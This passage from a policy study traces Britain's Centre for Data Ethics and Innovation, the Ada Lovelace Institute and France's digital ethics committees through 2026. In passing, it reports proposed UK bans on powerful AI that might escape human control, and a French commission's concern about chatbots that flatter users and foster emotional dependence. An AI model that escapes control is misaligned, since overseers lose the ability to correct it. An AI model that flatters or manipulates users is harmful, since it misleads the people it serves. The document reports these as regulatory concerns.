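Camrose was right about the terms, but they do not explain the decision. The 2021 rules allowed a one-year extension after the first two years and anticipated that members might serve a second term. Ministers could have kept the same people or appointed new ones, but they did neither. The pool was also a poor substitute for a board. Board members had been chosen through the public appointments process and held minuted meetings as a group, whereas officials would approach someone from the pool when they wanted advice on a particular project. Experts consulted this way have little opportunity to raise subjects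 that officials have not thought of or would prefer to avoid.

### A new name, three new homes and another panel

In February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping the word "ethics" from its title. DSIT split the unit up in January 2025, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Staff working on the public sector and algorithmic transparency joined an enlarged Government Digital Service. Those working on AI assurance, which means checking that a system does what its makers promise, went to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The researchers who studied public attitudes moved to the digital inclusion team.

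The department argued that specialists would be more useful close to the teams introducing the technology. It also promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. DSIT (2025) invited experts to apply that July, and the panel first met on 2 March 2026, about two and a half years after the CDEI's board had closed. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists an independent chair, Jeni Tennison, formerly head of the Open Data Institute, and 14 outside members. These include Lawrence and people from the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group and Mumsnet.

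The panel advises ministers and individual AI projects, including one exploring AI tutors for school pupils. Tennison reported in June that public bodies were finding it hard to test the answers of large language models, partly because they lacked collections of real queries paired with good, correct answers.

The panel is a pilot that will end its first term with an independent report. Tennison wrote that it is "not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. The panel's remit is AI in government, so it does not cover the technology companies that the CDEI's original terms had included.

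### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation committed £5 million over five years to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute's founding partners were the organisations that had helped Gardam plan his Convention.

The Ada Lovelace Institute kept the Convention's purpose but changed its form. In its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics* (2017), the Nuffield Foundation had wanted a space "upstream of government and regulation" where people with different interests could anticipate problems. Gardam's plan had centred on a small group of members and their working parties. The institute's founding prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, instead described "an independent research and deliberative body" that would carry out and commission studies, hold events and support fellowships. The institute would still use working groups for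 ethical "test cases", but as one method among several.

A research institute can publish more often than a council that must bring its members to agreement, which partly answers the worry about speed raised by Gardam's plan. But its findings are the work of researchers, so they lack the authority of a position agreed by people who began by disagreeing. Gardam had wanted members to sit as individuals, but the institute's first advisory board consisted of people from the partner organisations, including Antony Walker of techUK.

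The prospectus gave inequality and power more attention than Gardam had. Its main questions included how society should distribute the benefits of AI and how to ensure that those with power to shape society act with public legitimacy. The institute also planned to involve different groups of the public in its work, a part of his own plan that Gardam had admitted was unfinished.

When DCMS consulted on the CDEI, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) proposed a division of labour. The government's centre and the regulators would take the problems that were already visible, and the institute would do slower research on long-term questions. The institute also supported the plan for the CDEI to report to parliament and suggested a close relationship with the most relevant select committee. The proposed division relied on the CDEI lasting, and after the CDEI's dispersal the institute had no single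 counterpart in government with the same remit.

The institute's influence is easiest to trace in parliament. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, was one of three witnesses at a hearing in October 2025, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). The committee of MPs and peers was examining whether British law protects people from harm by AI. In a passage from the session published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that the government had ambitious plans for AI adoption but had done little about the risks, and that its promised AI bill would probably be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT. The committee's report in September 2026 called for a much broader bill. This is consistent with the evidence it heard, but the committee held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions, so the recommendation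 cannot be attributed to any single witness.

By the time of that hearing, the original five-year commitment had ended and the institute was still working on AI law and policy. The government had already closed the CDEI's board and broken up its successor.

### Closure, agenda and audience

Ministers could close the CDEI by administrative decision because no act of parliament protected it. They have no such power over the Ada Lovelace Institute, although the Nuffield Foundation could have ended its support when its first commitment expired. Both bodies therefore depended on a main patron. The Foundation was the steadier one, since it had supported the Nuffield Council for 27 years when it founded the institute, while the CDEI worked under seven secretaries of state in about five years.

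The two bodies differed just as much in who set their agendas. The CDEI's chair needed the minister's agreement to a work programme, and its first two reviews were assigned in the Treasury's Budget. The centre had no equivalent of the CCNE's right of self-referral. The institute can choose a subject that embarrasses the government or a technology company, though it must find the money for the work.

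The government promised to reply to the CDEI within six months. The law guarantees the CCNE less than that for most of its opinions, and the institute can expect far less. But the promise was a policy commitment, which a later government could drop without a vote.

By the standards of the bioethics councils, the CDEI failed. It never gained the independence that ministers had called critical, and its outside members lost control of its publications and later their seats. Its defenders point to its practical work. In the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), departing board members praised projects including a British-American prize for privacy-protecting technologies and a competition to reduce bias in AI systems. One of them, Marion Oswald, said the centre had "not been afraid to get into the 'nitty-gritty'". These are farewell tributes on the centre's own blog, so they should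 be discounted somewhat, but the compulsory transparency standard is independent evidence for the defenders' view.

The CDEI probably did become a useful delivery unit, as the government intended. The government had used the budget to call for a body that would promote adoption, and by 2021 the CDEI's terms described one. The earlier decision to make independent experts into helpers of a civil service team mattered more than the loss of the board in 2023, since the board already had little formal power. A delivery unit can write a good standard for disclosing how a department uses an algorithm, but its officials are badly placed to tell a minister in public that the department should not use it.

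### The Joint Committee's call for a regulator

The CDEI was supposed to find the gaps between Britain's regulators, but eight years later the gaps were still there. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* had reported that at least 13 regulators had a role in AI and that none was dedicated to it.

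The committee's examples of harm included systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. People often do not know a machine was involved, so they cannot easily complain. Existing law applies mainly when a system is used, which leaves responsibility with the organisation using it, such as a hospital or an employer, while the company that designed it can pass on its liability. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power and relies on developers to cooperate.

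The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems and outright bans on some uses. The bill would also create a single, independent statutory oversight body to monitor harms, receive concerns about the use of AI, issue codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) adds that the body would be able to take systems off the market, and that the proposed bans would extend to very powerful AI that might escape human control.

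This goes well beyond the CDEI, which ministers and most respondents agreed in 2018 should not be a regulator. It is closer to the HFEA, or to the commission with inspection powers that Mulgan wanted in 2016. An advisory council like Nuffield would not resolve the committee's main complaint, that nobody has the power to stop a dangerous system before its release.

The committee's plan depends on legislation, as the CDEI's independence did. Ministers had promised a law on the most powerful AI models in the King's Speech of July 2024, and Rijo noted that more than two years later no bill had appeared. In a letter to another committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

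The government's formal reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November 2026, but it had not published one by 17 November. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home.

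## France builds a digital ethics committee on its bioethics one, 2019 to 2026

Unlike Britain, which created a new government centre, France started its digital ethics committee within the CCNE, its existing ethics committee for biology and medicine. In July 2019, sixteen months after Villani proposed a digital committee modelled on the CCNE, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked the CCNE to set up a pilot version. The pilot, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), started in December 2019. In May 2024 the government created a permanent successor, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), but did not appoint its members until September 2025.

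### The pilot committee

According to the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), the pilot committee had 27 members, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers, and digital specialists from universities and companies. Some came from the CCNE and others from CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research. The director, the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, belonged to both. The committee wrote opinions on questions that authorities referred to it and monitored digital technology to inform public debate.

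The pilot committee largely copied the CCNE's procedure, with referrals and self-referrals, working groups and a monthly meeting of the full committee. It could also comment on narrower subjects in a press statement or monitoring bulletin (CNPEN, 2022).

The CNPEN issued nine opinions in under five years, on subjects including digital tools for ending the Covid lockdown, automated vehicles, chatbots, generative AI, metaverses, and systems that recognise people's faces, postures or behaviour. Another subject was whether researchers who change their names should be able to have them updated in digital papers they have already published. The committee adopted its opinion on generative AI on 30 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. That is faster than the year or two the Nuffield Council takes to produce a major report, but still slow compared with AI companies' release schedules.

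The CNPEN wrote two of the nine opinions jointly with the CCNE, one on AI in medical diagnosis and one on platforms that pool health data. Villani had suggested joint work on this kind of subject. Each joint opinion has a number in both committees' series, and both full committees have to adopt it. The CCNE approved the text on health data on 16 February 2023, and the CNPEN followed twelve days later. In medicine, the committees could address hospitals, regulators and professional bodies that could act on their advice, an audience that an opinion on metaverses lacked.

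*Pour une éthique du numérique* (Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, 2022), a book of the committee's work, presented the pilot as an experiment that would prepare for a permanent committee. All three editors now sit on the CCNEN.

### The decree of May 2024

The prime minister created the CCNEN by a decree of 23 May 2024. Its mission is to contribute to thinking about the ethical questions that digital science, technology and their uses raise, including AI. In its founding announcement, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), the committee lists opinions, reference documents, public debates and work with similar bodies abroad among its tasks. The president of the Republic, ministers, universities and recognised foundations, among others, can refer questions to it, and it can also take up questions on its own initiative.

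The new committee has a president and 20 members, with parity between women and men. The Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, France's highest administrative and ordinary courts, have one seat each. Ten members are chosen for their competence and interest in digital ethics, and ministers propose seven of them. Of the other eight members, six come from scientific research and two from civil society. The committee is smaller and more specialised than the CCNE.

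| | CCNE | CCNEN |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of parliament | Decree |
| Members besides the president | 45 | 20 |
| Seats for philosophical and religious traditions | 5 | None |
| Seats for associations or civil society | 6 | 2 |
| Term | Three years, renewable once | Three years, renewable once |
| Self-referral | Yes | Yes |
| Role before a change in the law | Organises the États généraux | None announced |

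The last row shows the most important difference. The CCNE owes much of its influence to the debate that the law requires before a bioethics reform. When the two committees announced the decree, neither mentioned a similar debate before digital legislation or any duty to consult the CCNEN about it. An act of parliament gave the CCNE its role, and a prime minister's decree could hardly impose the same procedure on parliament.

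A later prime minister could also repeal the decree without a vote. The CCNE began in the same position, so parliament may yet strengthen the new committee, but for now its independence has little legal protection. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l'année 2024*, by Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, places even the CCNE among bodies that call themselves independent but are not on a 2017 law's list of independent authorities.

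The CCNE handles the new committee's administration and finances. When the decree appeared, the CCNE also promised technical and logistical help and said the two would issue joint opinions on shared subjects. This arrangement saves the CCNEN, a committee of volunteers, from building its own secretariat, but makes it dependent on the CCNE, whose staff is small.

### Fifteen months without members

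It took more than a year to appoint the CCNEN's president and members. Emmanuel Macron appointed Kirchner as president by a decree of 25 February 2025, nine months after the committee's creation. The Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025) names 18 of the members and records that the two courts had chosen theirs that spring.

France's digital ethics committees adopted no numbered opinion for almost two years, between the CNPEN's last on 29 February 2024 and the CCNEN's first on 12 February 2026, while the use of generative AI was spreading quickly. The CCNE also loses months to slow appointments, but only half of its seats turn over at a time. The government could have avoided most of the gap by keeping the CNPEN's members in place until it chose their successors.

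Most of the members are academics or researchers. The CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) also lists a judge proposed by France's rights ombudsman (the Défenseur des droits), a director of the postal group La Poste, and the head of public affairs at a mutual insurer for hospital staff. Members are unpaid and do not answer to the bodies that proposed them. The CCNE, the data protection authority and the government's digital council each proposed one member, which gives the committee personal links to all three.

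When Kirchner was appointed, the CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025) described ethics as a strategic lever and promised to show that ethics, competitiveness and innovation reinforce one another. This resembles the CDEI's double task of examining a technology and encouraging its adoption. A committee that announces in advance that ethics and innovation are compatible may find it awkward to oppose a profitable product, though the CCNEN's first opinion did call for several outright bans.

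### The opinion on neurotechnologies

The CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026) covers devices that measure, analyse or alter nervous system activity, nearly always with digital technology. A brain-computer interface, for example, turns brain activity into a machine's response, which can help a paralysed person communicate. The committees asked which uses are acceptable and under what conditions. They considered only devices that exist or could plausibly exist soon, and warned that these will probably not "read thoughts" in the ordinary sense.

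The work began under the CNPEN. A joint working group had one rapporteur from each side: Catherine Tessier, a research director at the aerospace research office ONERA, and Jean-Antoine Girault, a neurologist on the CCNE. By October 2025 the group had held 20 hearings. In *Neurotechnologies*, his slides for a conference of a medical research institute's ethics committee, Girault (2025) gave the end of that year as the target for the opinion. The CCNEN adopted the text on 12 February 2026, the CCNE adopted it a week later, and the two committees published it on 7 April. The CCNEN's members had therefore joined a project that was already far advanced, and the opinion is better evidence of the pilot's method than of how the CCNEN will work on its own.

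The committees mainly distinguished between medical and other uses. They would let doctors use the devices for clearly defined purposes that the national health authority had approved, and patients would get help if a manufacturer went out of business and stopped supporting an implant. The committees want to ban invasive devices outside medicine. Devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull would count as medical devices, with controls on internet sales. Children and adolescents could use neurotechnology only for medical reasons or in research, because their nervous systems are still developing.

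The ban on non-medical implants is the most debatable of these proposals. The committees count autonomy among the values at stake, and a competent adult might want an implant and accept the surgical risk, as people do with cosmetic operations. The committees answer that the benefits outside medicine are at best very uncertain and that the consequences are poorly known. That is a good reason for caution today, but it would weaken if the devices became safe and useful. The committees allow for this by proposing a regular review, perhaps every five years, alongside revisions of the bioethics law.

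The committees recommend treating all neural data as sensitive personal data under European law, and as capable of identifying a person directly. They prefer that devices process it locally. They would bar companies from using it to target advertising or feed recommendation algorithms, even with the person's consent. They also want to ban devices that use recorded brain activity to trigger a bet, a purchase or a transfer of money.

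The committees recommended treating the use of neural data to hire, promote, punish or dismiss people as unlawful discrimination, and they proposed specific changes to the penal code. They did not ask for a ban on monitoring employees' brain activity, but an employer would have to consult staff representatives, run trials, study the effects and compare other solutions. In practice, it may be hard to keep what monitoring reveals out of personnel decisions. A manager who monitors drivers for drowsiness will learn which of them are often drowsy, and will find it hard to disregard that when deciding on promotions.

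This advice is specific enough for a legislator to use. Ministers had no obligation to reply, and the traceable follow-up came from the CCNE itself. The committees had asked for neurotechnologies to go on the agenda of the États généraux, the debate the CCNE was already running when the opinion appeared. In December the CCNE included neuroscience and AI in its Opinion 153, written to guide the next bioethics law. Although the CCNE was in effect carrying out its own recommendation, this gave the work a route to parliament. The CCNEN has no comparable route for subjects unrelated to health, such as facial recognition in the street.

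The two committees can also react more quickly. On 23 February 2026, the CCNE and CCNEN issued a three-page declaration, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques* (2026), after the European Commission published its first findings on addictive design at TikTok. They called for protective default settings for young users and simple controls over what an algorithm recommends. They wrote that responsibility should rest only with the designers, not with users or their parents. They extended the criticism to generative AI and "AI companions", chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They proposed no minimum age and stressed how hard it is to protect young people without denying them growing independence.

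### Other advisers on digital ethics

The CCNEN entered a field where other public bodies were already giving advice, whereas the CCNE has a recognised field of its own in bioethics. A 2016 law tasked the data protection authority, the CNIL, with considering the ethical and social questions that digital technology raises. The CNIL does this through public debates, according to its *Convaincre ou manipuler ?* (2026), which announced one for November on political messaging and foreign interference. This gives the CNIL's ethics mission a statutory basis that the CCNEN lacks. But the CNIL is also a regulator, and a separate committee can more freely criticise the rules the CNIL enforces.

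The AI and Digital Council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) is a closer rival. The government created it by amending the decree governing an older digital council on 4 September 2025, the same day it named the CCNEN's members. The council's own *The AI and Digital Council* describes it as independent but "under the authority" of the minister for AI and digital affairs. It has two co-chairs and 15 members, including four members of parliament and a representative of the CCNEN. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate houses its staff. The government may consult it on any draft law or regulation in the digital field, which gives it an explicit but optional role in lawmaking.

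On 20 February 2026 the minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked this council to set up a commission on generative AI and human vulnerability, with particular attention to children. Three days later the CCNE and CCNEN published their declaration on young people and addictive design. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* lists nine commission members, led by two psychiatrists, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, and the computer scientist Serena Villata. They held 55 hearings and found three main risks for users: handing over too much of their thinking to chatbots, becoming emotionally dependent on them, and suffering online abuse such as sexual deepfakes.

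The commission delivered its report, with 18 recommendations, to the president on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026), the commission wanted strict limits on systems that flatter users or imitate people excessively, and a multidisciplinary risk assessment that companies would have to complete before putting generative AI for the general public on the market. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) presented the report as a continuation of the president's thinking about digital technology and democracy.

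The minister's choice suggests that the CCNEN has little standing. The subject was within its remit, its members had been in office for more than five months, and the pilot committee had already written opinions on chatbots and generative AI. Yet the government did not treat the CCNEN's opinion as necessary before acting in 2026, whereas ministers under pressure over assisted reproduction in 2013 had waited for the CCNE's opinion, even if waiting suited them.

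Another reasonable explanation does not reflect badly on the committee. The minister wanted practical policy proposals and got them in under nine months from a group that included psychiatrists and a neuropsychologist, while the CCNEN's members come mainly from digital research and law. A government is entitled to its own advisers, and an ethics committee is more useful to the public if it does not work on a minister's orders. The CCNEN was also free to take up the same question itself.

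The commission was also not fully separate from the CCNEN. Villata and the law professor Célia Zolynski sat on both, and the digital council had proposed Villata for the ethics committee. The commission, like the two committees in February, concluded that users and their families should not carry the burden of protection. The shared members may have brought the idea to the commission, or both groups may have drawn it from the same research.

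The request fits a weak committee better than a settled division of labour. The two bodies' remits overlap heavily, since both cover the effects of AI on society, but they differ in their relationship with the minister, and she gave a prominent subject to the body under her own authority. One request, made so soon after the CCNEN's members took office, cannot settle the question. It would be more worrying if ministers kept making the same choice, or if the CCNEN stopped taking up subjects that ministers had given to others.

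### One committee or two

Some countries have responded to the overlap between biology and digital technology by combining their ethics committees. *National Ethics Forum 2023* (Hamm, 2023), a report by the Nuffield Council's director on a meeting in Stockholm, gives Denmark and Greece as examples of countries that were expanding and combining committees on bioethics, research ethics and data ethics. It contrasts this with Britain, where several independent centres give advice. The report also casts doubt on the French committees' 2024 claim that France was the first nation with a national committee of this kind for digital technology, because it refers to data ethics committees that already existed elsewhere.

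A combined committee suits subjects like neurotechnology or AI in diagnosis, which need doctors and computer scientists to work together. It would also spare France a second round of appointments and a second vote on each joint opinion, although the second vote caused little delay for the neurotechnology text, which the two French committees adopted a week apart. The legal benefit would be larger. If parliament had extended the CCNE's remit to digital ethics, the new work would have had a statutory basis from the start, and a standing committee could have continued it through 2024 and 2025.

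The drawback of a merger is that one group of volunteers would have to divide its attention between digital questions and embryos, organ donation and the end of life. A merged committee would need either more members, which makes agreement harder, or fewer specialists in each field. Merging would also leave a government with one fewer independent body that could contradict it. The pilot's record favours a separate committee on this point. Only two of its nine opinions were written jointly with the CCNE, and a bioethics committee would have had little reason to study most of the others.
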